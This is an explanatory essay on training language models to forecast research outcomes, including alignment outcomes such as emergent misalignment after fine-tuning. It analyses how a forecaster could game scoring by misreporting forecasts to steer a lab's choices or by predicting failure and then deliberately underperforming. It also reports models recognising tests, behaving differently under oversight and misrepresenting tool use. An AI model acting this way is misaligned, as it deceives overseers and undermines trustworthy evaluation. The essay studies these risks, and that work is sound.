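Whether training would teach a model to do this depends on the setup. The incentive is absent when the outcomes are already on record. In GRPO, it should also be absent if the lab runs one experiment and scores every rollout in the group against it. Steering the lab towards an easy experiment then helps every rollout alike, and subtracting the group average cancels the benefit. Forecasts for the skipped experiment don't contribute to training. The incentive appears when each rollout triggers its own experiment, or when a developer compares several forecasters and keeps the one that scores best on the experiments it selected.

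### Giving every experiment a chance

The lab can remove the incentive by giving every candidate some chance of running, whatever the forecasts, and dividing each score by the chance that the chosen candidate had. If A runs with probability a, its loss counts with probability a and is multiplied by 1/a when it does. These factors cancel, as they do for B, so the expected total is the sum of both losses.

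Honest forecasts then have a total expected loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Forecasting 0% for a method that works 60% of the time has an expected loss of 0.6, which raises the total expected loss to 0.6 + 0.0475 = 0.6475. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the lab to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

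The remedy needs both the random choice and the reweighting. If the lab ran the lower-rated method 10% of the time but did not reweight the scores, the forecaster would lose 0.22 by being honest and 0.10 by lying. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest forecasts uniquely best if and only if every option has a chance of being chosen. The 2014 paper shows that with a single forecaster, a lab can sometimes rule an option out, but only for exceptional forecasts, and a tiny change in any of these would make the random choice necessary again.

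The lab pays for this with worse experiments, noisier rewards or both. For honest forecasts in the example:

| Chance of running the lower-rated method | Average success rate of experiments | Standard deviation of the weighted loss | Largest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 49% | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 57% | 0.90 | 18 |
| 1% | 59% | 2.01 | 90 |

If the lab ran both methods every time, the standard deviation would be 0.22. With a 5% chance of running B, the lab loses only about 3 percentage points of success, but it needs about 17 times as many decisions to measure the average loss as precisely. Nearly all the noise comes from the rare times when the lab runs B and it works, because that loss counts 20 times. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst case grows without limit as an option's chance approaches zero.

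A developer might cap the weights to keep training stable, but this can bring back the incentive to lie. With a 5% chance and a cap of 5 instead of the full weight of 20, the lie would have an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for honesty.

Researchers have adapted the idea for choosing which studies to replicate. *Replication Markets* (2020) suggests giving every study the same 5% chance of being replicated and multiplying payoffs by 20 when it is. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 studies. The traders knew that the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random would be replicated. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets to training software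 agents.

### Ways to avoid random choices

A lab could instead score forecasts of a proxy that it observes for every candidate. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes this approach so that the decision maker can always pick the option that looks best. Five-minute pilot experiments like those in Foster and colleagues' study could serve as proxies. But the forecaster would then learn to predict pilot results, which do not always hold in larger experiments.

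Another possibility is to reward the result instead of the forecast. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends an option and predicts its outcome. They prove that the adviser's reward must work like a share in the project to ensure that it never favours a worse option. In the example, a share that pays 1 if the experiment works is worth 0.6 on average if the lab runs A and 0.05 if it runs B. Such a reward is close to rewarding a model for how its proposed experiments turn out.

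However, such a reward can encourage accuracy only about which option is best and what its value is. It gives no reason to be accurate about the rejected candidates or the range of possible results, which the lab needs to calculate an experiment's value. Boeken and colleagues show that the lab can add a small accuracy score for the chosen option, as long as the score is smaller than the difference in value between any two options. When two candidates are almost equally good, this limit leaves almost no reward for accuracy.

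Boeken and colleagues also suggest repeating the chosen experiment and subtracting an estimate of its random variation from the loss, so that unpredictable experiments no longer score worse. This works if the uncertainty comes from noise between runs. But if method A either always works or always fails, and the forecaster does not know which, every run gives the same result. There is then no variation to subtract, and the expected losses are again 0.24 and 0.0475.

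### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

An honest forecaster can also mislead a lab. Published results show how often a method worked for the people who tried it, which gives a conditional forecast. The lab needs a causal forecast of what would happen if it tried the method itself. The two differ when the reasons for trying a method also affect the result. Suppose strong teams prefer method X and weaker teams prefer method Y:

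| Method | Strong teams | Weaker teams | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% of 90 attempts worked | 20% of 10 | 56% |
| Y | 70% of 20 attempts worked | 30% of 80 | 38% |

These figures are made up, but the pattern is common in observational data. A forecaster that sees only the name of the method gets its best Brier score by predicting 56% for X and 38% for Y. But both kinds of team would do better with Y. In the notation of causal inference, the forecaster has learned P(success | X), but the lab needs P(success | do(X)).

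Telling the forecaster which team ran each experiment would fix the problem in this example, but real experiments may differ in many such ways, some of them unrecorded. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones, each accounting for more of the background. AI systems can easily make hundreds of these, and at least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The institute plans to test causal forecasts on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

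Machine-learning labs can do nearly the same by restarting a training run with a single change. Bansal et al. and Wang et al. used records from experiments of this kind, so their data are better evidence about causes than leaderboards that mix results from many teams.

Conditional forecasts can also go wrong if the lab learns something between the forecast and the choice. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Traders should pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads, because if they learn before the choice that it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

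*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when someone set up this market on the forecasting site Manifold, traders bid B up to 90%. The truth about B was due to come out before the market closed. A lab would create the same bias if it collected forecasts, ran pilots and then scored only the candidates whose pilots went well.

Dynomight proves that no payout rule can fix this as long as the market refunds bets on rejected options. Hanson considers the flaw minor because the bias disappears if forecasters know everything the decision maker knows and make their forecasts immediately before the decision. A lab that uses software to forecast and choose could easily meet both conditions. Meeting them would not prevent the false forecast about method A, however, because that lie works even when no new information arrives.

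### Forecasts that change the result

Forecasts can also affect how well an experiment goes, for example if researchers put less effort into a method that they expect to fail. Suppose its chance of working is 20% with no effort and 70% with full effort, and the lab's effort rises in line with the forecast q. The chance is then 0.2 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces. But the expected Brier loss is

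(0.2 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.5q)q² = 0.2 + 0.1q.

The loss is 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, so the forecast of 0% scores best. That forecast is false, because the method would still work one time in five, and making it halves the method's chance of working.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast over an honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about that effect, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. In their simulations of a simple setting, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they show that some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. Chan (2022),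 in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules that remove the incentive to misreport on such questions.

An accurate forecast can still do harm. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's forecast affects whether customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% tie for the lowest expected loss, at 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank safe over the one that makes a run likely. Similarly, a lab might abandon a promising method after a pessimistic forecast and never find out that an optimistic one would also have come true.

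A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a predicted failure leads a researcher to find and fix the bug that would have caused it. Boeken and colleagues show that a question can avoid these effects by specifying everything through which the forecast could influence the result. For example, the lab could ask whether method A will work after 100 hours of tuning on a fixed budget. The lab would then have to provide those 100 hours even if the forecast was pessimistic.

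The training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly fitting a forecaster to past outcomes, without rewarding it for having influenced them, leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts. Supervised training on a lab's records works roughly this way, but it would not stop the lab from settling on a self-fulfilling pessimistic forecast.

### When one model predicts and runs the experiment

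A model that also carries out the experiment can improve its score more simply, by predicting failure and then doing the work badly. For a method with a 60% chance of working, deliberate failure reduces the expected loss from 0.24 under honest effort to zero. If the model sets its own passing threshold, as models did in Kanke's study, it can make failure nearly certain without doing the work badly.

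*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies a related problem in which traders can take costly actions to influence the event they are betting on. In the simple case here, the lab could add one point for every success. If the method's chance of working is p, honest effort then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, while predicting and causing failure earns zero. Like the extra point that Chandak and colleagues gave for correct answers, this bonus preserves the incentive to report honest probabilities. But it also gives the model a reason to fake success, so the lab would need a reliable check on the result. It is safer to have a separate agent run the experiment without seeing the forecast.

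### Has anyone seen a model do this?

The theorems apply to forecasters that maximise their expected score, and a trained language model may not come close to doing so. The Manifold traders were people, and Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations calculated the best-scoring forecasts without training a language model. No published study seems to have tested whether a language model learns to give false forecasts for experiments it expects the lab to skip. Lin and colleagues' model learned to exploit a predictor's mistakes, which makes this conjecture more plausible.

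A lab could use experiments that take only minutes to test whether a model learns to influence which experiments the lab runs. The lab would let the model choose which ones to run and reward only its forecasts for those, then run the skipped experiments too, without using their results in training. If the model's forecasts for the skipped experiments became steadily more pessimistic than the results justified, while its rewarded forecasts stayed accurate, it would probably have learned to influence the lab's choices.

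## Which alignment questions resolve, and how well do models predict them?

Hardly any of the questions used to train forecasters are about alignment. For example, all nine of Wang and colleagues' research environments measure how well or how fast a model performs. Developers could also write resolvable questions about the outcomes of alignment research, such as whether a change to a model makes it more deceptive. Only one published project seems to have collected thousands of such questions and trained forecasters on them.

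### Predicting misalignment from the training data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small dataset. If the data have a narrow flaw, the model sometimes starts to misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Developers normally discover this by testing the model after fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a forecaster could predict it beforehand.

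Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will significantly increase the failure mode. The team made over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

Most of the datasets have 1,000 examples that look harmless. Ten each teach one failure in one subject. In one, an assistant answers finance questions with confident price forecasts and never mentions uncertainty. In another, the assistant plays down its coding ability and gives shallow help. The team kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six datasets contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 16 come from two public training sets, and in ten of these the team replaced 10–50% of the examples with bad ones.

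The answer to each question comes from multiple-choice tests:

1. The model takes a 200-question test on the failure mode before and after fine-tuning, answering each question 20 times. Exactly one of the four options is misaligned. In a sycophancy question, a user calls putting all their savings into high-risk investments "a bold and smart move", and the misaligned option praises the plan.
2. A statistical test compares the two sets of answers question by question. The misaligned option must have become more popular, with a p-value below 0.05.
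3. The increase must also exceed the model's normal drift, because any fine-tuning can shift the answers a little. The team measured this drift by fine-tuning each model on the six harmless datasets.

The question resolves to yes if the increase passes both checks. The threshold is the average increase after harmless training plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For example, if harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a multiple of 2 would put the threshold at 0.8 points. The team chose the multiple for each model so that harmless datasets would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. The team estimates that repeating the tests would change about 2% of the labels.

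### How well forecasters did

A developer would want to use past experiments on weaker models to predict what will happen to a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore trained forecasters on results from the 12 weaker models and tested them on the five strongest, using datasets that did not appear in the training questions. This left 2,336 questions for training and 426 for testing, of which 22% resolved yes.

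The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question that resolved to yes than to a randomly chosen one that resolved to no. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike the Brier score, AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
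|---|---|---|
| Each tested model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 | – |
| 17 frontier models, prompted | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, trained on the labels | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Past rate of each failure mode, nothing else | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 | – |
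| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four signals combined by a formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Inkling is an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Training it on the labels improved its predictions enough to overtake every prompted frontier model. But the forecaster in the sixth row, which ignores the dataset and the model and only looks up how often each failure mode increased in the training experiments, beat the trained Inkling on both measures. Always predicting the overall training rate of 24.6% would give a Brier score of about 0.174, so the trained Inkling's 0.165 is only slightly better.

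The prompted models' accuracy was close to chance. On a version of the test where half of the answers were yes, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. The five models in Bansal and colleagues' study correctly predicted whether a code change would raise or lower a score 69–82% of the time, on a task that differed in more than subject. Someone reading a code change can see what it is meant to do, while Chen and colleagues chose flawed examples that a monitor would miss. The prompted models also had to predict whether an increase would cross a threshold without knowing what the threshold was. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), an earlier paper on nearly the same task, also reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators could effectively spot the relevant signals by reading the data.

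The results are less certain than a test set of 426 questions would suggest. Each fine-tuning run resolves up to 16 questions, so the test set comes from only 27 runs on nine datasets. The answers are also correlated, because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. Across 200 different splits of the models and datasets, the best forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### The four signals

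The best forecaster is a short formula that combines four numbers, all of them available before the fine-tuning:

- α, the base rate, is how often this failure mode increased in the training experiments.
- γ, the targeted score, is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure. GPT-5 samples 100–200 of the examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the report into a score.
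- B, the broad score, is the highest targeted score that the dataset gets for any failure mode.
- b, the starting rate, is how often the model already picks the misaligned option.

The team put each signal on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the training questions. If p is the forecast, the result is

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

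When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if the targeted and broad scores are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the base rate is too. The targeted and broad scores have a correlation of 0.97, and dropping γ from the formula leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the minus sign before γ doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure are safer.

Reading the data matters most when the developer has to choose between datasets. For a fixed failure mode, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so on its own it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Adding the model's starting rate raises this to 0.70, and adding the scores from reading the data raises it to 0.79. But three of the four signals do not depend on the model, and the fourth has little influence, so the formula mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is and does little to predict which models it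 will affect.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions almost as well as the formula when its prompt included the same four signals. But its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than a constant forecast's, so past outcomes helped most in turning the signals into sensible probabilities.

### What training on these labels has shown

Training Inkling on reasoning worked much worse than training it on the labels alone, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had also found with GPT-4.1 on pairs of research methods. Chen and colleagues had the untrained model write up to 20 explanations per question and kept the best one if its forecast was on the right side of 50% (a Brier score below 0.25). The untrained model rarely predicted misalignment, so it produced an acceptable explanation for 87% of the questions that resolved to no but only 34% of those that resolved to yes. As a result, 12% of the answers in the training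 set were yes, compared with 26% in the original questions. A model trained on this set would learn to underestimate the risk even if the explanations were good.

Reinforcement learning would avoid this problem because, under GRPO with a Brier reward, every question can contribute to training. If misalignment emerges, a rollout that forecast 20% gets a higher reward than one that forecast 5%, although neither would have passed the filter. Chen and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to train a forecaster on these labels but did not try it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on alignment outcomes.

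They tested whether more labels would help, but only for the four-signal formula. Its accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off near 1,000 training questions. That is not surprising, because the formula fits only the base rates and five other numbers. A language model has far more to learn and might keep improving. The smaller training sets were also random samples of the same questions, which come from 154 runs on 20 datasets. The plateau therefore doesn't show what would happen with 200 datasets, which would give a forecaster many more kinds of flaw to learn from.

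### Do the tests measure misalignment?

A model's answers on a multiple-choice test may differ from its behavior in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues checked the connection indirectly by using their forecaster to clean a dataset. They took 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and removed 244 that seemed likely to cause misalignment. On the multiple-choice tests, all four models fine-tuned on the cleaned data were less misaligned than models fine-tuned on the full set, though for three the difference was tiny. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better.

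The team then had another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with the versions of GPT-4.1 and try to draw out bad behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full set and 2.91 after training on the cleaned set. None of these differences is statistically significant. Training on UltraChat seems to have done so little harm that cleaning the data had hardly any to prevent, so this experiment can't show whether the multiple-choice tests track open-ended behaviour. A forecaster trained on the labels might be learning to predict little more than test answers.

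Models can also distinguish tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of standard evaluation and 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to detect misalignment, the model's private reasoning included discussion of how it was being overseen in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in normal use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a question about whether training made the model worse can resolve to no even when training did make it worse.

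### Other outcomes that could serve as labels

Fine-tuning experiments are only one source of alignment questions. The table lists others, some of which nobody seems to have used yet.

| Outcome | Example of a question | What would settle it | Forecasts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of training | Will these data make the model more sycophantic? | Tests before and after training | Over 5,000 questions |
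| Behaviour after release | Will the next model mislead users about its tools more often? | A graded sample of real conversations | 60 predicted rates at OpenAI |
| Effect of a mitigation | Which of two methods will reduce deception more? | Benchmark scores | Some related pairs in general datasets |
| Carry-over to a new model | Will the better method also work on the next model? | The same test on that model | None known |
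| Reproduction | Will another team get the published result? | An independent attempt | None known for alignment alone |
| Validity of an interpretability method | Will suppressing a "deception" feature inside the model make it deceive less? | A behavioural test chosen in advance | None known |

Behaviour after release is the most realistic of these outcomes. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used these rates as forecasts and measured the real rates the same way after the release.

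When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, probably in large part because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, predicting 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2.

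These forecasts came from a simulation, but the same outcomes could train a model to make them. The model could predict the real rate from the simulated rates, the old model's rates and a description of what had changed, with a reward based on how close it came. Chen and colleagues suggest using deployment simulations to improve their own labels. However, each release gives only about 20 answers, and only the developer can see them. The labels also depend on a grader that reads models' reasoning, so they would become unreliable if models learned to hide their intentions in it.

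The records needed for questions about mitigations may already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. If the developers kept every method's score, they could pair the methods and ask which in each pair would work better. Unlike pairs taken from papers, these would include many ideas that failed.

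In the same project, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the result came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. A forecaster could predict whether the same recipe would work on the next model, and the developer could find out soon after that model was ready. Even if it worked, the recipe could improve scores on the ten measured failures and leave other failures untouched.

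General datasets of research comparisons contain some alignment questions too. The jailbreaking pair described earlier comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, which also included alignment as one of five topics in its comparison with human experts. Each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for alignment. In AI research, "alignment" often means training a model to give answers people prefer, so some of the pairs may have little to do with deception or control. Interpretability is probably rare in the dataset because the team left out papers that aimed to understand something.

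Labels that record whether safety findings hold up would be especially useful, but few researchers check the findings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that independent replications are uncommon in AI, and argues that researchers should treat every safety claim as provisional until other teams have tried to refute it. If researchers followed this advice, each attempt could also resolve a question about whether a claim holds up.

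AI agents could make such attempts cheaper, but their failures are hard to interpret. In Salunkhe and colleagues' tests, the strongest agent's success rate fell from the 41% mentioned earlier to 27% when it had to train the model first, and to 12% without the original code. Faraday, the agent presented in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), failed to replicate several results that its developers believed were sound, and they do not claim that any of its failures point to a problem in the original research. A forecaster trained on such verdicts would partly learn which papers are hard for agents to replicate. This would be a particular problem for interpretability, where a method can fail because the agent implemented it badly or because the original claim was wrong.

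### When researchers' preferences are the label

Some alignment proposals have no outcome that anyone could observe soon. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which depends on working out what a model believes and intends. They therefore used the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers in TASTE, their benchmark of judgment about AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test was not designed for. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

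Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. This gave the 77% mentioned earlier, which is probably slightly too low because the two scores in a comparison often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

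The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. More reasoning seemed to help it, since it scored 48% at the lowest reasoning setting. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, so it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. This is probably because models favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although both the models and the researchers were told not to focus on this.

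The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers revised their scores after a discussion while each model worked alone. But the researchers had only about six minutes to score each proposal and four minutes to discuss it.

A model trained on these labels would learn what ten researchers like, which may not be what works. Models already showed signs of this when the team put examples of past preferences in the prompt. They often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher favoured. Labels based on outcomes would require someone to carry out the proposals, which Opus 4.6 modelled on projects meant to take one or two people four months. People would still have to judge whether the results were valuable.

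Outcomes could still settle some of the researchers' disagreements. The team analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could often test those expectations, and a forecaster trained on past experiments might help predict the results. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighted or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, and an experiment could not settle which weights to use.

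## How scarce and slow are resolvable questions in alignment, compared with capabilities research?

Developers can generate thousands of resolvable questions about alignment, and answering them often takes less time and compute than answering questions about capabilities. However, many of these questions depend on the same few experiments, and hardly any of them are about the failures that could do the most harm, such as a model waiting for a chance to act against its developers.

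### How the datasets compare

The table covers the main datasets of machine-learning research questions from earlier sections. A chip-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100 or H200, which calculate at about the same speed.

| Source | Labelled questions | Share about alignment | Experiments behind them | Compute per label | Time to resolve | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues | 11,488 | Probably almost none | Up to 3,586 methods on 724 leaderboards | None beyond the original research | Already resolved | Which method scored higher |
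| Jiaxin Wen and colleagues | 7,585 | Perhaps 4% | Published comparisons | None beyond the original research | Already resolved | Which method won on more benchmarks |
| Foster and colleagues | 1,000 | None | 400–1,200 agent runs on 40 tasks | 10–29 chip-hours | A day | Which program led to the better final result |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,653 | None | 2,653 runs in nine environments | 65 chip-hours | Hours to days | Change in performance |
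| Chen and colleagues, *Alignment Forecasting* | Over 5,000 | All | 313–544 fine-tuning runs on 32 datasets | About a minute | Hours | Whether misaligned test answers became more common |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | 1,601 | All | 1,601 runs on ten failures | 0.5 chip-hours | An hour or two | How much a method improved safety scores |
| Williams and colleagues | 60 | All | About three model releases | A full release | Weeks or months | How often misbehaviour occurs in real use |

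Several of these figures are estimates. Foster and colleagues took their pairs from AI agents that ran each of 40 tasks ten times, for 24 hours per run. That comes to 9,600 chip-hours if the three models split the runs between them, and 28,800 if each model did all of them.

Wang and colleagues' experiments took 65 chip-hours on average, ranging from 16 for making a finished model run faster to 407 for improving a model's coding with reinforcement learning.

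Chen, Wen and Kirchner trained each model for about half an hour, less than a hundredth of Wang and colleagues' average, partly because Wang and colleagues trained a model from scratch in most of their experiments. But Wang and colleagues still used 37 chip-hours per label when they taught mathematics to an already trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, which was smaller than Chen, Wen and Kirchner's models of 2 to 7 billion.

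In *Alignment Forecasting*, one fine-tuning run resolves up to 16 questions, so 5,000 questions need at least 313 runs. The 17 models and 32 datasets allow no more than 544 runs. Each run goes through 1,000 examples three times. If an example has 500 tokens, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 30 billion × 1.5 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 11 minutes on one chip. If the run resolves 15 questions, that is less than a minute per question, plus the time for the tests.

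### Why thousands of labels may be worth only hundreds

A dataset that makes one model more deceptive will often do the same to others, so questions about the same dataset tend to share an answer. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If m questions share a dataset and their results have a correlation of ρ, then for measuring an average score they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. *Alignment Forecasting* has about 156 questions per dataset. If the correlation is 0.2, all 5,000 questions together are worth about 156 independent ones, and if it is 0.05, they are worth about 570. Testing more models on the same datasets would barely help. At a correlation of 0.2, the total could never exceed 32/0.2 = 160.

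The capabilities datasets have the same problem to some degree. Mule and colleagues use each method in about six pairs on average, and Wang and colleagues draw all their records from nine environments.

Turning results into pairs can also make a dataset look larger than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored about 150 methods for each failure, which would give 11,175 pairs. But the order of the 150 methods determines the answer to every pair. There are 150! possible orders, so the ranking contains at most log₂(150!) ≈ 873 bits, as much information as the answers to 873 yes-or-no questions.

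Alignment already has enough questions for training, judging only by their number. The forecasting projects trained on about 2,000 to 100,000 questions, and Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs. Testing is harder because reliably detecting a Brier score improvement of 0.01 takes about 3,100 independent questions.

A lab could get those by fine-tuning one model on each of 3,100 different datasets. At 11 minutes per run, this would take about 570 chip-hours, less than the total for nine average experiments by Wang and colleagues. Making 3,100 datasets with different flaws would be the hard part. Chen and colleagues made only ten datasets aimed at a single failure, using GPT-4o to write the examples and GPT-5 to check them.

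### How much published research is about alignment

Published papers are the largest source of questions about research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each one from its title and abstract.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
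|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Other counts use broader definitions and include more journals and conferences. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

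Jiaxin Wen and colleagues don't report how much of their dataset is about alignment. They mostly collected papers from the two years before mid-2025. If safety papers were as common among them as at the three conferences in 2024, about 320 of the 7,585 pairs would be about safety. The true number may be lower, because they excluded papers that aimed to understand something, and interpretability is the largest AI safety topic at these conferences.

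A developer could build a much larger set from safety papers alone. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 1,240 are about alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, areas where researchers often compare methods by score. If each of these papers yielded five usable pairs, the set would contain 6,200, slightly more than Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained on.

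Those papers would give a forecaster little practice with the most worrying failures. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers are mainly about scheming and deception. Another nine are about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), and five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Together these make up 2% of the total. A lot of work on these topics doesn't appear at the conferences, because many safety researchers publish only preprints or blog posts.

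### What labs could learn from their private records

AI companies probably have far more data than anyone has published. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. At $3 per chip-hour, an experiment like Wang and colleagues', which takes 65 chip-hours, would cost about $195. If 1% of OpenAI's spending, or $45 million, went to such experiments, it would pay for about 230,000 of them. That is nearly 90 times as many records as Wang and colleagues had, and a lab's records would include the failures that papers leave out.

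Foster and colleagues show how to turn such records into labels. Their agents improved programs by writing modified versions, then modifying those. For two programs with the same parent, the label marks the one whose descendants reached the higher test score. A program that starts badly but is easy to improve can therefore be labeled the better one, so predicting the label is closer to research judgment than predicting the next score. The label is also biased toward programs with good early scores, because the agents spent more effort improving them.

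Private records could also help with slow questions, because they can predate the model's knowledge cutoff. If a lab's old experiments never entered the model's training data, the lab can ask the model to forecast the outcome of a 2022 decision and score the forecast against what happened by 2026. The lab would have to check for indirect leakage, since training data about Muon's later success could help the model predict the result of an early internal test of Muon.

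Nobody outside these companies knows how many of their records concern alignment. If one in a hundred did, the 230,000 experiments above would include 2,300 separate alignment experiments. Chen and colleagues used about that many questions for training, but drew them from 154 runs.

### From questions that take days to questions that never resolve

Both fields have slow questions as well as fast ones:

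| Time to resolve | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Will fine-tuning on these data make the model more sycophantic? | Will this optimiser lower the loss of a small model? |
| Months | Will the method that reduced deception in this model also work on the next one? | Will the improvement hold in the next large training run? |
| Years | Will this approach to interpretability let developers detect hidden goals? | Will a new architecture replace the transformer? |
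| Never safely | Would this model betray its overseers if it could get away with it? | No close equivalent |

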